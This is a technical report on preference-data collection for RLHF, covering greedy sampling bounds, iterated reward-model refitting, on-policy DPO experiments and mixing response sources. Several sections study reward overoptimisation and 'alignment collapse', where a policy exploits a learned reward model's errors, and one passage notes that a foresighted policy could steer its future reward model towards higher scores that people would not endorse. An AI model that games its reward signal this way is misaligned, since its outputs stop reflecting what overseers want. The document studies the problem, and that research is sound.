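Zhao and colleagues tested the algorithm on synthetic problems with five possible responses and rewards linear in a ten-dimensional prompt vector. Sampling equal batches from the two policies gave a much lower loss than sampling the same number of pairs from the reference policy alone. The reference policy chose each response 20% of the time, so no response was rare. The result supports using intermediate samples, but the experiments did not cover cases where coverage is poor or involve a language model.

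### Greedy sampling

Developers could also update the policy after every comparison. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a procedure that samples one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy in each round. A person compares them, the learner refits the reward model to all comparisons so far, and the new policy is the exact KL-regularised solution for that reward model. The method is *greedy* because it uses the estimated rewards as they are, whereas optimistic methods add an exploration bonus to responses whose rewards are uncertain.

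Greedy learning can fail permanently without a KL penalty. If the first few labels make a good response look bad, a learner that always picks the response with the highest estimate never tries that one again, so it never discovers the mistake. With rewards between 0 and 1, the KL-regularised solution gives every response between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) times its reference probability, whatever the estimates are. The learner therefore keeps sampling an underrated response, and new labels eventually correct its estimate.

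Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, give a short proof that this is enough. They present it for direct ratings and extend it to preferences:

- The loss in round t is at most 1/β times the mean squared reward error under a policy between the current one and the target.
- The current estimate has to fit all earlier ratings. Its mean squared errors under the t − 1 earlier policies therefore add up to at most a constant times log(NT/δ), where T is the total number of rounds and δ the allowed probability of failure.
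- Any two KL-regularised solutions have density ratios of at most exp(2/β), so each earlier policy covers the policy in the first step. The mean squared error there is at most of order exp(2/β)·log(NT/δ)/(t − 1).

Summing over rounds gives a total loss of order

(1/β)·exp(2/β)·log T·log(NT/δ).

The average loss per round thus falls almost as fast as 1/T, and reaching an average loss of ε takes about 1/ε rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. Wu and colleagues had a similar bound with the *eluder dimension* in place of log T. This dimension measures how often estimates that fit all the earlier responses can still be wrong about a new one, and it can be large for flexible reward models.

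In the preference version, the reference response is a fixed baseline. The proof measures each reward error relative to the average error on reference responses, which removes the constant that comparisons leave undetermined. Using this baseline makes the data less informative. If each pair in the example's second batch contained one intermediate and one reference response, about 84 pairs per 1,000 would compare C with another response, instead of 140, and only about 10 would compare it with B. The standard error of C's lead over A would be 0.29 instead of 0.22.

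Greedy sampling also works for preference models that do not assume Bradley–Terry rewards. The goal is then an equilibrium policy, which does at least as well as any opponent when both are subject to the KL penalty. This policy is also an exponential tilt of the reference policy, but the tilt uses each response's probability of beating the equilibrium policy instead of its reward. Wu and colleagues prove that the total loss grows logarithmically with T, whereas earlier results for such models implied growth of order √T.

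### The price of going without a bonus

The factor exp(2/β) is about 7 when β = 1, 55 when β = 0.5 and 485 million when β = 0.1. The policy can still sample every response, but under a weak penalty it may sample some so rarely that the guarantee is useless. Two-stage sampling avoids this factor by training an accurate first reward model before sampling from the new policy. The number of samples needed in the first stage grows only as 1/β², but it also depends on D², which does not appear in the greedy bound.

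The guarantees for optimistic methods contain the eluder dimension in place of the exponential factor. Wang, Hong and Wang find that, for ratings, greedy sampling has the better guarantee when exp(2/β)·log T is smaller than the eluder dimension, and optimistic methods have the better guarantee when β is small. They tested both approaches with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions, over 5,000 rounds and values of β from 2 down to 0.0005. Greedy sampling had much lower total loss when the KL penalty was strong or moderate. With a weak penalty, it could stay concentrated on poor responses, and the optimistic method overtook it.

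In Wu and colleagues' simulations, with six responses and β = 1, the two approaches improved at about the same rate, and greedy sampling had a slightly higher total loss. That value of β favours greedy sampling because no response can become more than 2.7 times as rare as under the reference policy. The practical argument for greedy sampling is that it needs no measure of uncertainty, which is hard to compute for a large reward model.

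Wu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the exponential factor is necessary. They also prove a guarantee for the greedy policy using only reference data, which requires on the order of exp(2/β)/(βε) comparisons. Liu gives evidence that small β is a real problem in this offline case, using a single decision with many rarely seen responses, whose number grows with the dataset. The data cover the target policy well, yet the greedy policy can lose a constant fraction of the maximum reward once β falls below roughly that maximum divided by the logarithm of the sample size. A pessimistic method avoids this failure. For observed rewards, this confirms Song and colleagues' conjecture that a KL penalty cannot replace pessimism when the data cover only the target policy. It does not settle the online case, where new labels can show which responses were overrated.

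### What the guarantees assume

The two-stage theorem needs a reasonably small D². For unrestricted rewards, D² is at least about as large as the global coverage coefficient, which is extremely large for long responses. The guarantee is therefore informative for language models only if a limited set of features determines the reward and the reference policy's samples vary in all of them. For policies with linear features, Kim and colleagues design a first sampler that removes the dependence on the reference policy's coverage.

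The factor e^B multiplies the sizes of both batches and is about 22,000 when rewards range from 0 to 10. Clipping the scores of a separate reward model keeps B small but can leave the model unable to represent the true reward. DPO's implicit reward has no such limit, so the theorem does not cover plain DPO.

Both guarantees also assume exact policy optimisation. In a small problem, developers can get exact samples by *rejection sampling*, drawing responses from the reference policy and keeping each with a probability proportional to exp(r̂1/β). The example's intermediate policy needs about eight draws for each response kept. Long responses and small β can make the number of draws enormous, so developers train a policy with PPO or a similar algorithm instead. A policy that stops short of the exact solution may still be a useful sampler. A policy that collapses onto a few phrasings is a more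 serious failure, because it can give other good responses far less than the e⁻⁴ share that the proof relies on. Optimisation error in the final policy adds directly to its loss, and more labels do not reduce that error.

Realisability may be the hardest assumption to satisfy. In the length example with β = 0.25, the intermediate policy writes C, the worst response, 26% of the time. Adding an equal number of pairs from that policy to the reference pairs changes the best length multiplier θ from 0.5 to about −0.2. The final policy writes C only 0.2% of the time, but it also writes B, the best response, half as often as the reference policy does. Its regularised objective is about 0.04, which is better than the intermediate policy's −0.17 but worse than the reference policy's 0.08.

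## Collecting new comparisons in every round

A second batch of labels improves coverage, but the policy changes again once developers use those labels to train it. Developers can repeat the cycle, each time labelling responses from the newest policy, refitting the reward model and training the policy again. *PARL* (2023) describes the method that Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2017 as this kind of loop. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* applied it to language models in 2019, including runs where people kept labelling new samples while the policy trained.

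Anthropic also repeated the cycle for the assistant it described in 2022. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) says the aim was to fix reward models that were poorly calibrated on high-scoring responses, where data were scarce. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says it is more common to alternate reward learning with policy training than to fit the reward model once. Alternating has a drawback, according to the survey, because standard reinforcement-learning algorithms assume a fixed reward and every refit changes it.

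*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes periodically retraining the reward model on the current policy's responses as the state of the art, citing the reports on InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant, Llama 2 and Gemini. All four reports date from 2022 or 2023, so they show that the practice was established by then, but not how often laboratories collect new preference data now.

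### How each batch improves the next

Kim and colleagues explain the benefit of repeated collection with what they call the *coverage improvement principle*. A large enough batch guarantees that the newly trained policy is within a certain distance of the target policy. Policies that close to the target cover it better than the starting policy might, so a second batch of the same size is more informative and reduces the distance further.

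In each round of a simple form of on-policy DPO, the current policy writes two responses to each of n prompts, and an annotator compares them. The developers minimise the DPO loss on this batch alone, with the original policy π0 as the reference and no exploration bonus. They then use the resulting policy to write the next batch.

The theorem covers policies that tilt π0 by a weighted sum of d features. The distance between two policies is the distance between their weights, and the target is at most R from π0. Let C(ρ) be the largest covariance coverage coefficient for the target among sampling policies within a distance ρ of it. C(0) is 1, because the target covers itself perfectly, and C(ρ) is never more than exp(2ρ). If the current policy is within ρ_k of the target, then with high probability the next one is within ρ_{k+1}, where

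ρ_{k+1}² = (A/n)·C(ρ_k), with A = 52·d·exp(4βR)·ln(9βRn/δ)/(λβ²).

Here δ is the allowed probability of failure, and λ is the smallest within-prompt variance of the features in any direction under the target policy. The formula holds if ρ_{k+1} is no larger than R or 1/(2β). A barely changes from round to round, so the progress comes from changes in C.

Suppose R = 4, β = 0.25 and C(ρ) takes its largest possible value, exp(2ρ). Let the batch be large enough for the first round to halve the distance.

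| Round | Distance bound before | Worst coverage coefficient | Distance bound after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2,981 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 55 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 1.7 | 0.048 |
| 4 | 0.048 | 1.1 | 0.038 |

The second round uses the same number of labels as the first but reduces the bound much more. By the fourth round, coverage is almost perfect, and only a larger batch would bring the policy much closer to the target. If all the pairs came from the reference policy, the coefficient would stay at 2,981 and the bound would fall only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs. Four batches would bring the bound to 1.0, and reaching 0.038 would take about 2,700 batches.

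The formula gives a smaller distance only if the batch size n is greater than A·C(ρ)/ρ². In the example, batches a quarter as large would leave the bound at 4 after every round. Training might still succeed, because the formula gives only an upper bound, but success would not be guaranteed.

Kim and colleagues prove that when n is above a threshold proportional to C(R), the squared distance after K rounds is at most the larger of two terms. The first shrinks by a constant factor each round, and the second is a floor that falls as 1/n and doesn't contain C(R).

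### How many comparisons this saves

When β is about 1/R, reducing the distance to ε takes on the order of C(R)/ε² comparisons from the reference policy, by the offline lower bound. On-policy DPO needs on the order of the larger of

R²/ε² and C(R)·ln(R/ε),

ignoring further logarithmic factors. With the values in the example and ε = 0.1, these formulas give about 298,000 for offline learning and 11,000 for on-policy learning. With ε = 0.01, they give 30 million and 160,000.

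The exponential separation that Kim and colleagues describe applies only to the term that contains coverage, where ln(R/ε) replaces 1/ε². For small ε, the other term dominates, and both methods need a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε². The saving then levels off at a factor of C(R)/R², or about 186 in the example. It is still large when the reference policy covers the target badly, but small when coverage was good to begin with.

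The batches can differ in size. The required size, A·C(ρ)/ρ², is high at first because coverage is poor, much lower in the middle, and high again at the end because the remaining error is small. If C(ρ) grows fast enough with distance, batches can shrink quickly after the first, and one large final batch then provides the required precision. The total is then of the same order as the first and last batches combined, and the number of rounds no longer depends on ε. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers may benefit from collecting more labels early and late in training.

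The constants are too large for planning, as in the two-stage theorem of Zhao and colleagues. Even with two features and the most favourable λ, the four rounds in the table would need nearly four billion comparisons each to succeed with 95% probability. The theorem also assumes that the target policy is realisable, that its responses vary in every feature direction, and that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If the annotator is a language model whose preferences differ from people's, repeated collection leads to the language model's preferences.

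### Tests of on-policy DPO

Kim and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy DPO on two tasks. For summarisation, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model for five rounds. In each round, a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model chose the better of two new summaries for every prompt. The off-policy version instead made five passes over the first round's comparisons. Averaged over five runs, on-policy DPO scored much higher according to both the reward model and a separate language-model judge. The off-policy version stopped improving early and got worse after the first pass.

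The general chat experiments started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, used prompts from UltraFeedback and set β to 0.05. An 8-billion-parameter reward model provided the feedback. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.0% | 31.4% |
| Off-policy DPO, three passes | 41.3% | 41.2% |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.8% | 37.6% |
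| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.4% | 43.5% |

On-policy DPO improved in every round and finished ahead of off-policy DPO by 4.1 points on the length-controlled measure and 2.3 points on the raw one. The chat results have no error bars. Off-policy DPO did slightly better on some other benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, it scored 57.2%, compared with 55.5% for on-policy DPO.

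The on-policy version probably used more labels than the off-policy version. In the summarisation test, it received new labels in all five rounds, giving it five times as many. For chat, Kim and colleagues match three rounds with three passes but give no label counts. If the chat test followed the same design, the on-policy version had three times as many labels. A fairer test would give off-policy DPO three labelled pairs per prompt from the starting model. Without that test, we cannot separate the effect of better coverage from the effect of more labels. Researchers also disagree about why fresh samples help.

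A fixed reward model, rather than people, labelled the comparisons during these runs. Its labels are cheap and perfectly consistent, so the unequal number of labels matters little to developers who use such a model, but it matters a great deal to those who pay people for each comparison.

Developers who already have a reward model can also skip the comparisons and train the policy to match differences in the reward model's scores, which Kim and colleagues call reward distillation. Scores carry more information than noisy choices. In their analysis, the error falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n, until it reaches a minimum set by the reward model's error.

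However, repeated distillation can apply the same reward more than once. The existing method REBEL measures each round's change from the previous policy. With a fixed β, this weakens the KL penalty every round, just as moving the KL reference does, and the policy eventually puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. In the chat test, REBEL's length-controlled win rate peaked at 43.8% in round 3 and fell to 42.9% by round 5. A version that subtracts part of the reward already reflected in the policy kept improving and reached 44.1%. The difference is small but consistent with the analysis.

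### Which old comparisons to keep

The algorithm in the theorem trains only on the latest batch, but in practice developers also have all the earlier batches. Wolf and colleagues tested what to do with them over four rounds of RLHF. In each round, a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model chose between them. The researchers trained a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model, with some further runs at 160 million, and optimised the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They used eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which had four.

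One study compared three training sets for the reward model: all batches so far, the latest batch only, and a sample of 1,000 comparisons drawn equally from all batches. To isolate the effect of this choice, the researchers restarted the policy from the supervised model in every round. By the fourth round, all three did much better than a single round of RLHF. When the KL divergence passed about 200, the single-round policy's gold score fell below zero, while the other three policies' scores stayed positive. Training on all batches worked best, particularly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. The sample from all batches worked slightly better than the latest batch alone.

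In the fourth round, keeping everything meant training on 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. Wolf and colleagues connect its success with the earlier finding that more data reduces overoptimisation. The set-ups differ, but Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance, so a batch of 1,000 may be too small wherever its responses come from. Keeping the old comparisons makes practical sense either way, because all three options require the same number of labels and keeping the old ones adds only computation when refitting the reward model.

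The comparison between rounds is more informative about coverage. When developers use only the latest batch, the reward model learns from 1,000 comparisons in both rounds 1 and 4, and the policy starts from the same place. The main difference is that a trained policy wrote the round-4 responses. The round-4 policy was much better, which suggests that labels on a trained policy's responses are more useful than the same number of labels on the reference policy's. This result comes from the configuration with only four seeds.

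Combining old reward models worked less well than keeping old data. With 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or the weights of all the reward models so far was no better overall than using the newest one. With 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score did nearly as well by the fourth round as keeping all the data.

### Why the latest batch can mislead a simple reward model

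Old comparisons can matter even when labels are unlimited. In the length example, B is the best response, C is too long, and the reward model can only multiply length by θ. Suppose β = 0.25 and people label unlimited pairs in every round. The pairs come from the reference policy in the first round and from the policy that the previous round produced in each later round. The reference policy's true reward is 0.08.

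| Round | C's share, latest batch only | True reward | C's share, all batches | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 0.06 | 26% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.2% | 0.04 |
| 3 | 69% | −0.46 | 0.4% | 0.05 |
| 4 | almost 0% | 0.00 | 0.5% | 0.06 |

A reward model trained only on the latest batch swings back and forth. As before, labels on the first policy's responses lower θ from 0.5 to −0.3. The second policy almost always writes A. Most of its informative pairs compare A with B, which trains the reward model to reward length again and raises θ to 0.8. The third policy then writes C more than two-thirds of the time. The results get worse even though every batch is perfectly labelled and comes from the newest policy.

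Keeping all batches prevents these swings because the reward model still has to fit the earlier comparisons with C. The true reward recovers slowly and passes that of the reference policy in the sixth round. An equal sample from all batches would give the same result here, because labels are unlimited and only the mixture matters. But in the experiment, training on the equal sample was only slightly better than training on the latest batch, so most of the advantage of keeping all batches probably came from the number of comparisons.

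This process has a fixed point at θ ≈ 0.2. The policy trained against that reward model produces pairs on which 0.2 is again the best fit, and its true reward is 0.13. Wolf and colleagues call such a reward model *performatively stable*, a term from the study of models that change the data they later learn from. Under existing theory, repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is well behaved and a small change in the reward model changes the responses only slightly. They note that PPO generally breaks the second condition, since a small change in the reward model can produce a very different policy. A stronger KL penalty makes the policy less sensitive. With β = 0.5, the swings in the example shrink from round to round even if developers keep only the latest batch.

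### Restarting the policy

Developers must also choose where policy training starts in each round. According to Wolf and colleagues, Anthropic's 2022 project restarted from the supervised model each time. This discards the previous round's optimisation, along with any bad behaviour that the policy learned from a flawed reward model. Developers can instead continue from the latest policy, or start from a weighted average of its parameters and those it started from.

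Restarting was the most reliable option in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover, with mean gold scores at or below zero in the third and fourth. The researchers attribute this to prolonged training, which leaves little variety in the policy's responses. Such a policy is also a poor source of comparisons, because its two responses to a prompt tend to be alike. Averaging the parameters gave steady improvement, especially with the larger reward model, but it never did better than restarting and didn't fix the runs that had overoptimised most.

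OCRM, the staged method of Ackermann and colleagues, seems to support the opposite conclusion, since it continues from the latest policy and most of its gain came from using that policy as the KL reference. The strength of the KL penalty may explain the difference. Wolf and colleagues set β to 0.0001, while Ackermann and colleagues used 0.05. These values are not strictly comparable, because the two reward models may have had different scales. But a policy that reaches a KL divergence of 200 has changed a great deal, and continuing from it is riskier than continuing from one that a stronger penalty restrained.

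The starting parameters and the KL reference are separate choices. If training reached the optimum, only the reference would affect the result. In practice, training stops after a limited number of steps, so a restarted policy may end up less optimized than one that continues. Wolf and colleagues accept this drawback of restarting and suggest that parameter averaging might catch up after more than four rounds.

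### Diminishing gains

In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed in each round when they kept all the data and restarted the policy. Most methods improved little after the third round, and every design still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth. Each batch of comparisons comes from policies already trained, so the new reward model is accurate on their responses. The restarted policy first moves towards those responses and then past them, to responses that nobody has labelled.

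A second measurement shows this pattern. Wolf and colleagues put the proxy and gold scores of the policy's responses on the same scale and measured the distance between the two distributions using the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which can reveal differences among the highest scores that an average hides. During policy training, the distance first fell, then rose again at high KL divergences, most steeply in the first round.

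This measure can still miss errors because it compares the overall spread of the two sets of scores, not the two scores of each response. A proxy that gave the right scores to the wrong responses would have a discrepancy of zero. Although a rising value is a clear warning, a low value is therefore only weak evidence that the reward model is accurate.

These experiments also lack a run that collects 4,000 comparisons of samples from the supervised model in a single round. They show that four rounds are better than one, but not how much of the gain developers could have gotten by collecting all the labels at the start.

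### How a policy influences its future reward model

The swings in the length example arise because each policy determines what the next reward model learns, but policy training treats the reward model as fixed. *PARL* had already criticised standard RLHF for ignoring this dependence when it fits the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues study the consequences for policy training by treating repeated RLHF as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader and produces the data, which the reward model, as the follower, is then fitted to.

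A leader that takes the response into account should maximise its score under the reward model that its own data will produce. Gauthier and colleagues show that this amounts to ordinary policy training with a different reward for each response:

r̂(x,a) + ⟨g, I(x,a)⟩.

The response's *influence*, I(x,a), is the direction and rate at which the reward model's parameters would move if the response had slightly more weight in the training data. The vector g is the direction of parameter change that would raise the policy's average score fastest. The inner product of I(x,a) and g predicts how much producing this response would raise or lower the policy's future scores.

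In the length example, the first reward model gives C the highest score, but labels on C lower θ, which lowers the score of every response longer than A. The extra term for C is therefore negative. Ordinary training leaves this term out. Gauthier and colleagues call the result *alignment collapse*, in which a policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on its responses fails to remove them. New labels may correct one error, but by then the policy may be exploiting another.

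This kind of foresight does not guarantee better behaviour. The leader still maximises a learned score, and it gains from any response that would make the next reward model give higher scores, whether or not people would agree with them. The evidence that foresight improves alignment comes from an analysis of linear reward models and from experiments, not from a general theorem. The derivation also assumes that the reward model's loss has a single minimum and curves upwards in every direction. The researchers checked this assumption at 81 points while training a small neural network, and it failed at every one.

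### A correction for the feedback loop

The exact term is too expensive to compute for a large network. *Foresighted policy optimisation* (FPO), the remedy that Gauthier and colleagues propose, considers only how training on a response would change that response's own score. For direct ratings, the correction is proportional to

−(r̂(x,a) − r(x,a))·‖∇r̂(x,a)‖²,

where ∇r̂ is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's parameters. It lowers the reward of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones, by more when a single label would change the score a lot. This simpler version has a clearer benefit than the exact term because it always pushes against the reward model's error. But it requires the true reward r, and developers who knew that would not need a reward model.

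A second version, called lookahead, estimates the error from the last two reward models. If a response's score fell at the last refit, the method lowers that response's reward, on the assumption that the reward model still overrates it. The version for comparisons applies the same idea to the difference between two responses' scores.

The first test was a simulation with ten-dimensional actions and a known true reward. The reward model had two hidden layers of 32 units and trained on the 50 latest samples, with five new ones added in each of 4,000 rounds. Ordinary training approached the best action and then drifted away. FPO reached it, but had an unfair advantage because this version used the true reward.

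The simulation also showed when the correction is unnecessary. With hidden layers of 256 units, ordinary training largely avoided the collapse. Increasing the buffer from 1 sample to 500 did not reliably help, but keeping every sample let ordinary training come close to the best action. These results used five seeds each and agree with the length example, in which the reward model fails because it is too simple and forgets its earlier data.

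Gauthier and colleagues then trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct for 500 rounds with one prompt each. In every round, the policy wrote eight short responses, and they trained it to imitate the one with the highest score, calculated with or without the correction. A simulated annotator compared that response with a reference response, and they trained only the last layer of the reward model on the result. Another language model then judged the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA.

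| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with the annotator's preferences, against ordinary RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO, against ordinary RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with the annotator's preferences, against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The version that consulted the annotator about all eight candidates had the larger gain, but ordinary RLHF received only one label per round. Lookahead FPO used no extra labels, so its comparison with ordinary RLHF is the fair one. The evidence for its gain over ordinary RLHF is weak, because the one-sided p-value is 0.029 (0.057 two-sided) and reflects variation between questions rather than between training runs. Each method was trained only once.

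The simulated annotator makes the result harder to interpret. It was a frozen copy of the starting model and favoured responses whose words it assigned higher probability. A correction based on its preferences therefore pulls the policy back towards the starting model, much as a KL penalty would. That pull, rather than foresight about the reward model, might explain the more truthful answers. A comparison with the untrained model, or with ordinary RLHF under a stronger KL penalty, would help to separate these explanations.

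The reward model in these runs also learned from each comparison only once, when it was new. Developers who keep all their comparisons might gain less from the correction, because keeping them alone removed most of the problem in the simulation.

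## Mixing sources of responses and choosing pairs adaptively

In a simple repeated scheme, the newest policy generates both responses in every new pair. Developers can also take some responses from elsewhere, such as the reference policy, an existing dataset or a different model. Mixing sources protects against the newest policy being a poor source of comparisons, but it leaves fewer labels for the responses that policy generates most often. Adaptive methods choose the source, or the individual pair, by estimating which labels would be most informative.

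### What a mixture guarantees

Suppose a share α of the labelled responses comes from policy π and the rest from another source, ν. The data distribution is then μ = απ + (1 − α)ν, which is never smaller than απ. For every response,

π(a|x)/μ(a|x) ≤ 1/α,

so the mean squared reward error under π is at most 1/α times its value on the data. With α = 1/2, the limit is 2 for both sources at once. Unlike the coverage coefficients of a single reference policy, it doesn't depend on how much the two policies differ or how long the responses are.

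In the three-response example with β = 0.5, where A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, an equal mixture of the reference and target policies lowers the target's density ratio for C from 26 to 1.9 and the factor √(1 + χ²) from 2.8 to 1.1.

In the worst case, n labels from the mixture are only as useful as αn labels from π itself, but the mixture limits the damage when π is a bad source. After the unlucky first batch described earlier, the intermediate policy produced C, the best response, only 0.2% of the time. An equal mixture with the reference policy would raise this to 0.6%. However, the bound covers only the policies that contributed data, so it does not cover the new policy produced by the next round of training.

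Meta's Llama 2 project mixed open-source and new comparisons in roughly equal numbers. It started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons, kept them in the training data throughout, and added about 1.4 million new ones (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023, *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*).

### Mixing datasets, mixing within pairs, and mixing only in the KL term

Developers can combine pairs that each come from a single policy, or they can pair responses from different policies. The choice affects which responses are compared. The table shows the number of informative pairs per 1,000 when the reference and target policies in the example contribute equally.

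| How the pairs are made | Pairs comparing C with another response | Pairs comparing B with C |
|---|---|---|
| Target policy writes everything | 380 | 160 |
| Each policy writes half of the pairs | 200 | 82 |
| A coin flip picks the policy for each response | 230 | 54 |
| Each policy writes one response per pair | 260 | 26 |

For a reward model that scores responses separately, the mean squared error in predicted reward differences on the target policy's pairs is at most twice that on the mixed pairs, under all three mixtures. When each policy generates one response, the mean squared error on the mixed pairs is the sum of the within-prompt variances of the reward error under the two policies, plus the squared difference in its means. This sum is at least the variance under the target policy, which is half the mean squared error on the target's own pairs.

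A preference model, which judges two responses together, gains less from pairs that mix sources because it may need two responses to be compared directly, rather than each with a third. If one source is much better than the other, a reward model trained on mixed pairs can predict most labels by recognising which source each response came from, without learning what makes a response good.

Song and colleagues combine old and new responses without labelling the new ones. HyPO (hybrid preference optimisation), their variant of DPO, minimises

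DPO loss on the labelled pairs + λ·KL(π‖π0),

and estimates the KL divergence from the current policy's samples. The extra term stands in for the limit on KL divergence that bounded reward scores give RLHF and that plain DPO lacks. Developers tune its weight λ because they don't know the right limit.

In a general chat test with Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions, DPO lowered the average score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO requires sampling throughout training, but not a reward model or a value network. Because the fresh samples have no labels, they don't correct reward errors.

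### Experiments that vary the share of on-policy data

*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) is the most direct test of mixing labelled data. Li and Khashabi trained two 8-billion-parameter models with DPO, using responses from an existing dataset, responses from the model itself, or equal numbers of both. Every method used the same number of pairs, and a 27-billion-parameter reward model labelled the model's own responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two public preference datasets.

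| Method | Llama 3.1, UltraFeedback | Llama 3.1, HelpSteer2 | Tulu 3, UltraFeedback | Tulu 3, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.4% | 24.4% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Dataset's responses | 27.9% | 24.8% | 14.2% | 14.7% |
| Model's own responses | 27.3% | 25.1% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| HyPO | 27.9% | 27.2% | 18.1% | 18.2% |
| Half of each (SimpleMix) | 29.4% | 29.1% | 20.6% | 21.1% |

The mixture beat the single sources by an average of 3.0 points for Llama 3.1 and 6.0 points for Tulu 3. The 6.03-point average gain in the paper's abstract matches only the Tulu results. An equal split also did better on both models than the other ratios Li and Khashabi tried, but the ratio had no clear effect on how much results varied between runs.

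The sources seem to complement each other because each works better on different tasks. Training Llama 3.1 on its own responses beat training it on the dataset by 5.7 points on mathematics prompts and 7.0 points on coding, but did worse by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 points on personal recommendations.

Li and Khashabi also tested whether the dataset helps merely by adding variety. They made Llama's responses more varied by raising the sampling temperature or prompting it for a different answer. Win rates were between 21.4% and 26.9%, all below the mixture's 29.4%, and the responses had much lower rewards. Keeping only the best 40% of the dataset's pairs by reward, and mixing them with an equal number of the model's own, improved results further. The dataset includes responses from GPT-4, so much of the benefit may come from better responses.

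In these experiments, Li and Khashabi took all the "on-policy" responses from the starting model (the reference policy, in this report's terms) and did not refresh them during training. They mixed these responses with those of outside models. The best share could be different for a policy that has already changed.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, did refresh the samples. They trained each model with DPO for two rounds, using either the UltraFeedback responses or the current policy's own responses in each round. The same preference model labelled all the pairs. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

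| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Dataset | No training | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | No training | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Dataset | Dataset | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Dataset | Own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own | Dataset | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own | Own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama 3, the strongest starting model, did best with its own responses in both rounds. Phi-2, the weakest, did best with the dataset in both rounds, although the differences were small. Zephyr did best with the dataset first and its own responses second, and the reverse order was 11 points worse. Both orders use equal shares of the two sources, so the share alone does not determine the result.

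In the researchers' explanation, the policy needs varied responses early on and high-quality responses later. To test this, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama 3, which were better but less varied than the dataset's. In the first round, Llama's responses raised the win rate by 5.4 points and the dataset's raised it by 12.7. In a second round, after a first on the dataset, Llama's responses added 8.6 points and the dataset's added 3.0. Zephyr's own responses gave the largest second-round gain, 12.5 points, so responses from the current policy seem to have some advantage beyond quality and variety.

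Sun and colleagues turn this into a rule for choosing the source before each round. For each prompt, a preference model compares each of two responses from the current policy with each of two from the dataset. If the current policy wins more than half of all these comparisons, the rule selects its responses for training, and otherwise it selects the dataset. Across five models and two loss functions, the rule selected the source with the better result in 22 of 24 cases, though some of the differences between sources were under one point. In one of the two misses, which used a loss called SLiC-HF, the rule selected Llama 3's own responses in the second round, and training on them cut the win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

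### A precomputed design for half of the data

Kim and colleagues' sampler takes half of its data from the current policy and half from an *optimal design*, a distribution over prompts and responses that they construct to make the comparisons informative, rather than taking it from an existing source. Developers can compute this distribution before training.

The construction uses the feature vector φ(x,a) with d dimensions, and the within-prompt covariance V that defined feature-based coverage. It has three steps:

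1. For each prompt, find the distribution over responses that makes the largest value of (φ − φ̄)ᵀV⁻¹(φ − φ̄) as small as possible, where φ̄ is the average feature vector under that distribution and V is its covariance for that prompt. This quantity is proportional to the variance of a response's estimated reward. A classical theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz implies that its largest value can be brought down to d.
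2. Subtract each prompt's φ̄ from its features, and solve a similar problem over all prompts and responses together.
3. Keep only the prompt frequencies from step 2, and use the response distributions from step 1.

For the resulting design, the largest value over all prompts and responses is at most d². Kim and colleagues leave open whether it can be of order d.

Two rounds of DPO are then enough. In the first round, the design's half of the data limits the error on every response, so the new policy covers the target policy well. In the second round, the new policy's half gives an accurate estimate where the target policy puts its probability. Mixing the sources requires at most twice as much data as using either one alone. If β is of order 1/R and ε is below order 1/d, reaching an error of ε requires on the order of d·R²/ε² comparisons per round, ignoring logarithmic factors. R is again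 the largest distance between the reference and target parameters. The error is the standard deviation, within prompts under the target policy, of the difference between the learned and true weighted sums of features. The reference policy's coverage does not appear in the bound.

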